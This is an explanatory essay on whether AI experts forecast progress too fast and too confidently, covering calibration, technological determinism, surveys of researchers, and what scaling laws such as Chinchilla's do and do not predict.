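# Expert overconfidence in rapid AI progress and the role of scaling laws

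## The claim that experts expect AI to advance too fast

Many of the estimates that governments and investors use for when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given ability, or have a given effect on the world, come from people who build or study the technology. Some critics think these are the wrong people to ask. They argue that technical experts expect AI to advance faster than it does, and are more confident than they should be, because they extrapolate from growth in computing power and data. Others think experts expect AI to advance too slowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, describes more than a decade in which researchers kept underestimating how soon the next breakthrough would come.

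Most of the dispute concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a model by giving it a huge body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts the text well. The loss is its average prediction error. Training takes a lot of calculation, called compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the model's size, the amount of training data and the compute.

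Researchers measure a trained model's abilities by scoring it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and the human authors checked, reports that training compute for leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The best score on MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 (GPT-3) to over 86% by 2024 (several models). A forecast in this field is usually a date or a score with a probability attached, such as a 50% chance that some model passes a given mark by 2030 or a 90% range for next year's best result.

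### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the criticism goes like this:

1. Technical expertise in AI brings a single-track belief, the expectation that progress will continue along one known path, with no serious weight on stalls, detours or other paths.
2. Experts therefore forecast by extending the growth of compute and data.
3. An extrapolation of this sort leaves out much that can slow progress or divert it, such as a shortage of data, a lack of paying customers or a reluctant public.
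4. The omissions mostly point one way: had forecasters counted them, they would have expected slower progress.

Conclusion: expert forecasts are too fast and too confident.

Several critics each make part of this argument, but none makes all of it. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 newsletter essay by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, comes closest. They wrote it after news reports that three leading developers had run into problems with their next models, and after industry figures who had promised more scaling began to talk about something else. They argue that AI forecasts rest on crude extrapolation of trends, and that business and social factors shape the outcome at least as much as technical ones. They conclude that the "tendency to overemphasize the technical dimensions" among "techies" "tends to result in overconfident predictions".

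But their criticism is of industry insiders, and they think universities have just as much expertise. They also think that extrapolating a trend takes little technical knowledge, which weakens the link between premises 1 and 2. And they blame financial incentives as much as training. Ilya Sutskever, they say, had reason to talk up scaling while OpenAI was raising funds, and reason to talk about its limits once he led a smaller company with less capital. This plausibly explains why insiders' forecasts deserve less trust, but it doesn't show that the forecasts err in one direction, since the same motive first favoured optimism about scaling and then doubt.

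The evidence for the single track itself (premise 1) is mostly testimony. A commentary in Fortune (2025) treated the industry's faith in scaling as groupthink and quoted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reminding an audience that "these are not physical laws". The quotation is also evidence against groupthink, because Nadella was publicly doubting scaling after his company had bet heavily on it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces confident forecasts to beliefs about history and technological change that technical knowledge cannot settle. If this is right, the single track may be common among experts without being a product of their expertise.

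Premise 2 has better support, some of it from the experts themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names the scaling of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the key drivers of AI's gains to date. DT Next's *Hidden constraints* quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By that rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence.

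The claim that forecasters ignore the obstacles is more doubtful. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra discusses his idea that the outside world limits the speed of development: a self-driving car or a booking agent has to fail under real conditions before its makers can fix it, and people may not want to be the test subjects. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several things that could end the present run of scaling, including its cost, the supply of hardware and training data, and a ceiling on what the current training method can achieve. It calls forecasts beyond a change of method "quite vacuous". But premise 3 is about the numbers in forecasts, and a forecaster can list obstacles without adjusting the number for them, so these lists don't refute it. *From AGI to ASI* itself asks researchers to develop models that would predict when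 the inputs will reach their limits.

The argument depends on premise 4, because omissions that made some forecasts too early and others too late would make them unreliable without biasing them toward rapid progress. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, gives a reason to expect such a bias. People who are hopeful about AI are more likely to enter the field, so experts tend to be optimistic even before they gain expertise. In a collection of past predictions, researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who gave earlier dates than outsiders. AI Impacts lists the planning fallacy and wishful thinking as other possible causes, and acknowledges that the gap might reflect what the experts know.

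There is a catch in combining this with the rest of the chain. As AI Impacts notes, selection distorts forecasts that rest on personal judgment, and has less hold on those that follow an explicit procedure anyone can check. Extending a compute trend is such a procedure, or can be. A critic who says that experts mechanically extrapolate has therefore given away part of the case that their temperament sets the dates. (Part only: someone still has to choose the trend and decide where to stop.)

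Some of what an extrapolation leaves out would speed up progress. A forecaster who counted only chips and text would miss better algorithms, which have doubled the effective compute budget roughly every nine months, according to an estimate cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* discusses a trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and warns against extending it much past tasks that take a person a month. Its first reason is that progress will probably accelerate once AI does a significant part of AI research, and its second is that compute growth may slow around 2030. Premise 4 assumes an answer to the empirical question of which effect is larger.

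### Too fast, too sure, or too narrow

"Too fast and too confident" sounds like one failing. It covers at least two, and the single-track charge brings in another.

Direction of error is whether forecasts, on average, expected progress earlier than it came (too fast) or later (too slow). Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Forecasters are overconfident if their ranges are too narrow, or their probabilities too extreme, for their accuracy.

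A forecaster can be overconfident and still underestimate progress. For example, a forecaster might predict that the best score on a certain test next year will lie between 40 and 50%, and call this her 90% range. If the best score turns out to be 62%, she has underestimated progress. She was also overconfident. A well-calibrated forecaster misses one such range in ten, so a single near miss would prove little. But if her uncertainty followed a bell curve centred on 45%, her range implies a standard deviation of about 3 points, and she gave a score of 62% or higher a chance of roughly one in ninety million. A collection of forecasts like hers would be excellent evidence of overconfidence, but no evidence that experts expect AI to advance too fast.

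Conversely, a forecaster can be well calibrated and still expect milestones too early on average. Suppose a forecaster names, for each of ten milestones, the year by which it has a 50% chance of having happened, with a 90% range from two years before that date to twelve years after. Five milestones arrive one year early, four arrive nine years late and one arrives nineteen years late. Half came before the 50% date and nine of the ten fell inside the 90% range, as they should, yet the milestones came an average of five years after their 50% dates. Date forecasts are prone to this because a milestone can arrive decades late but can't arrive before the forecast is made.

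Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that if experts give a milestone a 50% chance of being reached by a certain date, that date should prove too early about as often as too late. On one set of milestones, it found that of the expert forecasts that missed, six were too early and six too late. This count shows how often forecasters erred in each direction, but it would not reveal a few very long delays. Asterisk adds, however, that most of the errors were small.

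Reasoning from a single model is a flawed method, even when it produces an accurate forecast, and it tends to produce narrow ranges. Suppose the range of 40 to 50% came from one trend line. The forecaster then puts a weight of 70% on that trend and 30% on a new training method that would bring the score to about 62%, with a standard deviation of 3 points around each. The total variance is the variance within each path plus the variance between them, which is 9 + (0.7 × 0.3 × 17²), or about 70. The standard deviation therefore rises from 3 points to more than 8. Her central estimate moves by only about five points, but a result of 62% is no longer extremely unlikely. The path she had left out was faster than the trend here, but it could as easily have been a stall.

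### Which experts, and forecasts of what

Critics and defenders of the claim often cite different experts. Academic AI researchers make up much of the sample in the large surveys. They know the methods, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish papers without being good at judging trends across the field. Staff and leaders of the big laboratories see unreleased models and have money at stake. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that their inside information gives them a few months' head start at most, which is little in a three-year forecast. The two groups' forecasts can differ widely. Gizmodo reports that a panel of experts gave a 23% chance to the rapid progress that technology leaders describe.

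AI forecasters are a smaller group, working at organisations such as Epoch AI and METR, which measure compute and model performance and extrapolate the trends. Premise 2 fits them better than any other group, though they also tend to publish their assumptions, so others can criticise them. Economists mostly ask about output and jobs instead. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They are usually not domain experts, which makes them a useful comparison, because if expertise causes the error, they should show less of it. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill in forecasting should count for more in forecasts of AGI.

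Forecasts differ in what they predict as well as in who makes them. Test scores are the clearest target, because a benchmark gives a number on a known day. Other forecasts cover practical effects, such as how widely people use AI and how it affects productivity, employment or security. Human-level AI is the most famous target and the worst defined. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Impacts surveys cover both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the full automation of labour. In the 2023 survey, the median dates for the two were 69 years apart.

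The frictions in premise 3 hardly affect test scores, because a model can do better on an exam without a regulator's permission or willing customers, though a shortage of data might hold it back. For practical effects, these frictions could be decisive. Factory electrification in the United States, an example that Sarma and colleagues use, took two to four decades to show up in productivity across the sector, though they caution that software spreads faster than electric motors did. The same person could easily underestimate next year's test scores and overestimate how quickly AI will change the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 might both be right.

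### What would count as evidence

Supporting the claim requires forecasts recorded in advance, with dates or ranges, and results that came later on average than forecast. Showing overconfidence requires results that fell outside the stated ranges more often than the probabilities allow. Blaming extrapolation requires evidence that forecasters who rely on compute trends err on the fast side by more than forecasters who don't. If superforecasters or the general public predicted equally fast progress, the error might be real, but expertise would not explain it. Results that mostly came sooner than experts expected would count directly against the claim for the target and group in question.

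Narayanan and colleagues had no such record. Their main example is a decade of overoptimism about self-driving cars, and they suggest analysing all the predictions prominent insiders made over the last ten years. One technology is weak evidence for a general rule. Ten benchmarks can also be weak evidence if a single new training method raises all ten scores in the same year, because the ten forecasting errors then come from the same mistake.

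Forecasts of human-level AI are also difficult to evaluate. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues treated AGI as an event that had not yet happened, which left no resolved forecasts to score. Until AGI arrives, people can check only the predicted dates that have already passed, all of which were too early. They can't yet identify predictions that are too late.

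## Belief in a single path of technological progress

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own fixed course, whatever people and institutions choose. According to Premise 1, AI experts hold a narrower version of this view and expect progress to continue along the one path they know. Historians debated determinism long before anyone applied it to AI forecasts. In the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, Smith (1994) credits Karl Marx with starting the modern debate by writing that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists.

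### One avenue of advance

Forecasts of AI progress depend more on the claim that technology develops in a fixed order than on Marx's remark about what machines do to society. In the classic defence of this claim, *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) argued that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He held that no society can reach the steam-mill without passing through the age of the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through the age of electricity.

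He offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along one frontier. Most advances are small steps, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict the general abilities of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead. He argued that technologies should arrive in order because people can't build what they don't yet understand, and can't build it cheaply until other industries are ready. Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. Many centuries later, Watt and Boulton still had trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder.

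Heilbroner thought this made his view no more than plausible, since he knew of no empirical studies. He also denied that it could be used to predict when discoveries would happen. Someone who believes in a single path of technological progress may know what comes next but not when, and could expect AGI in 2030 or in 2130. People who cite determinism to support a confident date are making a stronger claim than Heilbroner did.

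The best-known reply is *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Its main example is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled penny-farthing because it was fast and dangerous, while many women and older men thought it unsafe. It looks like a primitive stage on the way to the modern bicycle only in hindsight. People also disagreed about what the air tyre was for. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it started winning. The low-wheeled bicycle with air tyres prevailed only after these groups agreed on what a bicycle was for. Pinch and Bijker argue that the history of a technology looks like a straight line because people trace it back from the design that won. Heilbroner partly concedes this when he writes that advances look incremental "particularly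 in retrospect".

Politics can also shape steady improvement in a technology's measured performance. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990) traces how the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles went from moderately accurate, and suited to attacking cities, to accurate enough to attack enemy weapons. After 140 interviews with engineers, officers and defence officials, MacKenzie concluded that politics had shaped this improvement along with physics, and that it was not a natural result of technological change. On a chart, the improvement would still look like a technology maturing.

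Social choices can speed up a technology as well as slow it down. A forecaster who accepts Pinch and Bijker's argument therefore has reason to widen the range of dates she predicts from a trend, but no obvious reason to move the centre of that range later.

### Inevitable, or inevitable if the money lasts

"AGI is inevitable" can mean that AGI will come whatever people do, which is determinism. It can also mean that AGI will come if companies keep investing. That is a conditional forecast, and even someone who expects the investment to end can accept it.

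Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by some year if investment keeps growing and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and thinks investment has a 70% chance of continuing to grow. Her overall probability should be (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.1), or 45%. If she forgets that the 60% figure assumes growing investment, she will give 60% as her overall probability, and a survey that collects only the final figure won't reveal the mistake. Premise 4 depends on omissions like this one, which make forecasts too early. But a forecast can also be too late if the forecaster assumes spending will stay at its present level and companies then spend far more.

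Heilbroner's sequence is conditional, holding only for societies that want to develop and use the technology. He also thought that incentives partly determine which areas advance. For example, the French and later the English tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system didn't take root in either country because there was too little government or market interest. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, high labour costs and no guild traditions. Heilbroner even treated determinism as a feature of a particular period, in which markets had unleashed technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary, so technology seemed to advance on its own.

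### Where the belief comes from

Fisher and Severini looked for determinism in the AI debate itself. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who think that AI could soon reach AGI and transform society, and skeptics, who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form:

| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil) | It is likely, if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible (Nick Bostrom) |
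| Skeptics | Long-range predictions of technology are meaningless or not worth making (Margaret Boden) | Prediction is possible, but transformationalists use the wrong model or rate of growth (Theodore Modis) |

Only the strong transformationalists are determinists in the full sense.

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who takes a side must answer three questions, at least implicitly. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would people recognise it if it did? How far ahead does it make sense to predict technology? Will innovation accelerate, hold steady or stagnate? They think science cannot prove an answer to any of these. A researcher may know how to train a language model and still have no special authority on whether growth over the last two centuries is a guide to growth in the next century.

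Some of the history that Fisher and Severini tell also counts against premise 1. Henry Adams, one of the first people to extrapolate technological progress to infinity, was a historian. In the 1900s he started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that the curve would go vertical by 2025 at the latest. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that the great majority of his colleagues, in universities and in industry, were deeply skeptical of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. That is one man's impression, and opinion may have shifted since, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that expertise in AI leads to the belief.

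In 1983 Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, predicted an inevitable technological singularity, a point at which progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what lies beyond it. He was surer of this than of the technical process that would bring it about, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". A critic could fairly call his prediction overconfident, but he didn't assume a single path of progress, because he wasn't extrapolating from a known method.

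Confidence in the weak form can come from the strong one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) rejects the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relies on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys still reflect those arguments, because the respondents may already have believed them. Only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran.

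Fisher and Severini work from the writings of prominent people, so they can show where an argument came from but not how many researchers accept it. They are also too quick to conclude that evidence cannot answer the third question. People can measure the pace of innovation from the record it leaves.

### Exponentials, S-curves and bottlenecks

Kurzweil's long dispute with Modis is about the shape of that record. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. An S-curve starts the same way but levels off towards a ceiling. Its usual formula is the logistic function, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time when y reaches half the ceiling. The proportional growth rate is r(1 − y/K), so at 1% of the ceiling the curve is growing only 1% more slowly than an exponential would.

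An exponential curve and an S-curve are nearly impossible to tell apart early on. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while two others follow S-curves that start at the same value and almost the same growth rate but have ceilings of 1,000 and 2,000. After five years, the exponential is at 32 and the S-curves are at 31.0 and 31.5, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After fifteen years, the exponential is at 32,768 and the S-curves are at about 970 and 1,885. Even with excellent data from the first five years, a forecaster could not have determined whether there was a ceiling or where it was.

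Modis holds that everything subject to competition meets natural limits, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies level off, but claims that a new technology takes over each time, with a steeper curve than the last, so that the whole series grows exponentially. They therefore disagree about whether a successor will arrive before the current technology reaches its limits. Kurzweil treats the arrival of successors as a law and traces it back to the Big Bang, which places a great deal of confidence in technologies that nobody has invented. His belief also differs from premise 1, since he expects every known path to stall.

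Modis's own record is a warning to skeptics. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the growth of internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. Internet use was also an easy case, because a percentage of the population cannot exceed 100%, so he only had to estimate how close to that limit it would get. To his credit, Modis had called his figure notional and said that new data might change it. But he still made the error he saw in Kurzweil, that of reading the future off a fitted line. A skeptic who says that AI has reached the top of its curve needs independent evidence of the ceiling.

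Fisher and Severini suggest thinking of long-run technological progress as a race between bottlenecks and the innovations that remove them. Each innovation adds to what later inventors can use, but bottlenecks become harder to remove as technology grows more complex. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If they grow equally fast, progress is roughly steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and progress accelerates towards a singularity. A real economy could move between these cases.

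Some of the evidence points towards stagnation. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep progress constant. But a field can still accelerate if it adds researchers and chips fast enough to outweigh the falling return on each one. The transformationalists hope that AI will supply the extra research effort. Daron Acemoglu, an economist on the skeptical side, doubts this because a system that learns from human behaviour may only replicate it. Technical knowledge helps researchers test at least parts of that disagreement.

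### Closeness and confidence

A prediction from the sociology of technology is the opposite of premise 1. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) includes a diagram of how uncertainty about a technology varies with closeness to the research. Uncertainty is high among the people who produce the knowledge, because they have seen the failed tests and the awkward judgments. It is lowest, forming the trough, among people one step removed, such as managers and users who are committed to the technology but don't do the research. It rises again among outsiders and supporters of rival technologies.

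In AI, the certainty trough would make investors, executives and policy advisers more confident than the researchers who train the models. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) examine the public statements of influential tech commentators and conclude, as their title *Creating certainty where there is none* indicates, that the certainty is unfounded. This fits the pattern, but commentators who hedge may attract less attention, so the best-known ones could sound certain however close they are to the research.

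The certainty trough also has exceptions. Lahsen, who interviewed and observed climate modellers, found it hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users, because people at many sites build different parts of a climate model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at identifying their models' shortcomings. Producers and users are similarly hard to separate in AI. An engineer who improves the chips and a researcher who tests finished models are both close to the technology, but they see different weaknesses.

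A large survey from University College London (UCL) seems to test this belief directly. In summer 2024 the researchers emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), lists both "a sense of technological inevitability" and a diversity of views among its findings. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the diversity. It concludes that "distance lends enchantment" and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it.

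The figures are evidence against any strong version of premise 1. About half of these researchers declined to endorse the claim that AGI is inevitable, which they would not have done if AI expertise reliably produced that belief. Even those who agreed may not believe in a single path, because the survey question was about whether AGI is inevitable, not how it would be achieved. In a separate survey that O’Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% of 475 members of an AI association thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

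To show that uncertainty rises with closeness to the technology, the researchers would have to compare people at different distances from it, and they report no such comparison for AGI. They could have made one, because they asked how far each respondent's job involved AI, and 75% answered "mostly", 20% "somewhat" and about 5% "slightly". But they don't break down the AGI answers by this question. They also didn't survey the executives and commentators whose certainty they contrast with the respondents' doubts.

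They also treat disagreement as uncertainty. The survey didn't ask for probabilities, so it doesn't show how sure respondents were. A group can split 51 to 24 even if every member is sure of the answer, or agree unanimously even if every member has doubts. Some of the 25% who chose neither may have been undecided, while others may have objected to the term AGI, which the survey left undefined. The question also set no timeline, as Tech Brew noted in 2025, so people who expect AGI in two years and people who expect it in 200 could both have agreed.

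A comparison between sectors is the nearest thing to a test of closeness to the technology. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to name hype as their main worry about AI (7% against 4%), as the trough would predict if firms are closer to the technology. But many firms only apply AI, and some university researchers work on the methods behind the leading models. The sample was also self-selected, as O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge. Their response rate of 7.6% corresponds to the number who started the survey, while the 4,260 in the final analysis are about 4.3% of those invited.

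### Hedgehogs and foxes

Single-track thinking might make forecasts worse, whether or not expertise causes it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics and compared them with what happened. He also sorted the experts by how they reasoned, using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explained the world through one organising idea, while foxes combined many. The foxes' probabilities matched events better. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialties, where they had the most knowledge to defend their idea with.

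An AI researcher who thinks that scale explains everything sounds like what Tetlock called a hedgehog, an expert who relies on one big idea. Tetlock's findings are a reason to distrust the researcher's certainty, but not to think the predicted dates are too early. He found that experts' style of thinking mattered much more than their opinions, and that there were hedgehogs among both optimists and pessimists. Modis, who boasted of having fitted more S-curves than perhaps anyone in history, is at least as likely to be a hedgehog as Kurzweil.

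Tetlock also found that simple statistical rules that extended recent trends did at least as well as the experts, and that more sophisticated models beat even the foxes. This complicates applying his work to AI, because someone who extends a compute trend and reports the margin of error may resemble the statistical rule more than the hedgehog. The hedgehog is the person who still believes in the trend after it has broken and explains every missed date as a short delay.

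Political events also have no equivalent to the steady growth of computing power. A forecaster loses less by concentrating on one quantity when that quantity drives the outcome. To find out how far Tetlock's result applies to AI forecasting, researchers would have to assess forecasters' reasoning styles in advance and then score their predictions.

### Forecasts that people act on

Belief that technology will follow a set path can also help to keep it on that path. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. The semiconductor industry came to use this prediction, known as Moore's law, as a target. From the 1990s its members published shared roadmaps of what future generations of chips would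 require and when, and suppliers of machines and materials planned around those dates. A company that expected its rivals to meet the schedule had to spend enough to meet it too.

Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. So the trend always depended on what people chose to do. It lasted while companies paid for it, and they paid partly because they were confident it would continue.

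Fisher and Severini expect something similar of AI. Vinge had already argued in 1993 that the advantage of being first would drive people to build superintelligent machines regardless of the consequences. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Investors who expect AGI pay for more compute, the compute produces better models, and more investors then come to expect AGI. The UCL survey hints at a similar effect among researchers, since those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but it can't show which opinion came first.

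A forecast that succeeds in this way may be accurate without being evidence for determinism. If investors lost confidence, spending would fall for every company at about the same time, and forecasts that had seemed independent would fail together. A prediction of dangerous AI can even make itself wrong if it persuades governments to restrict the technology. Investors' confidence can lead them to fund a larger model, but it doesn't determine how much better that model will be.

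## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

Researchers use scaling laws to predict how much better a larger model will be, and the laws work well for one quantity, the loss. Most people who ask for an AI forecast want to know other things, such as which jobs a model will be able to do, and predicting those from a scaling law requires several further assumptions. According to premise 3, such an extrapolation leaves out much that could slow or divert progress.

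### The formulas

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss followed a power law, meaning that it shrank by a fixed proportion each time they multiplied an input, such as model size or compute, by a given factor. With plenty of training text, the loss L depended on model size as L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. For compute the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. They saw no sign of the trend flattening at the top of their range, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

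Their advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text did not last. They recommended that a developer with ten times as much compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers then built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, so ten times the compute would mean about 3.2 times as much of each. To check this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as the earlier Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, where it scored 67.5%, over 7 points higher.

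Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule, the plan for how quickly parameters change during training, for every run. This made shorter runs look worse than necessary and skewed the comparison. For about two years, experts had a sound trend in the loss but poor advice about how to follow it. Correcting the mistake produced a better model for the same compute, an improvement nobody could have predicted from the original curve.

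Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.
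- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to their results, as is E.

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes about 100 times the compute. The size and data terms then fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.81.

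At a loss of 1.94, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14% (e^(−1.94)). At 1.81, the probability is about 16%. The hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the loss above E, and another hundredfold increase would remove about half of the rest. The formula thus already includes diminishing returns, and it doesn't show what a model can do at 16% that it couldn't do at 14%.

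The constants needed correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They then refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

| Predicted loss | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both | No limit on either |
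|---|---|---|---|
| Constants published in 2022 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Constants refitted in 2024 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The two versions of the formula give nearly the same prediction for Chinchilla, which had actually been trained, but different predictions for the larger model. Under the refitted formula, no model of any size could reach the loss of 1.81 that the published constants predict. In this case, the error in the published constants made progress look faster than it should have.

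Besiroglu and colleagues also found that Hoffmann and colleagues had been overconfident about the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Hoffmann's team had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they had probably done fewer than 500. The error arose because their fitting software had stopped too early. The refit still supports their practical advice of about 20 tokens per parameter. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, this ratio is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run, so their choice of ratio depends on how many customers they expect.

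Later experiments suggest that the law is robust but easy to miss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted it to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings per model size, but got an accurate one with 256. They still warn that extrapolating the loss from small models compounds small errors. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". The laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they may break down beyond the observed range.

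### From loss to test scores

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reported that lower loss tends, on average, to go with better performance on other tasks, but individual tasks vary a lot. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores change with loss and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

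The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. A second study included ten of the same tasks, and three of them behaved differently there. On one test of common sense, scores went up and down in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. A noisy upward trend can still help a forecaster, so these results don't mean that 61% of forecasts fail. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better methods might make more tasks predictable.

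Sudden jumps in ability have attracted the most attention. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size did little better than chance while larger ones succeeded. Researchers came to call such abilities emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump can come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and then 95%, its share of solved problems goes from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 60%. Steady improvement on the steps then looks like a sudden jump on a chart of solved problems.

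This reply is useful to a forecaster who can find the smoother measure in advance. The leap is still real for the user, because, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out, what matters in a mathematics question is whether the answer is exactly right. A new measure also doesn't always remove the leap. Lourie and colleagues cite later research in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent". There is also evidence that certain abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold, and a forecaster whose models all have losses above that threshold has no data about what happens below it.

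*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way to predict some jumps in accuracy. The researchers gave models hints of varying strength, which produced smooth gains even in models that scored near zero without help. They fitted accuracy as a function of model scale and hint level, then set the hint level to zero to predict how a larger model would do unaided. In their main example, a standard fit to the same models' unaided scores predicted too much progress, while a flat line through near-zero scores would have predicted too little. Forecasts based on such scores can therefore err in either direction, depending on the curve the forecaster chooses.

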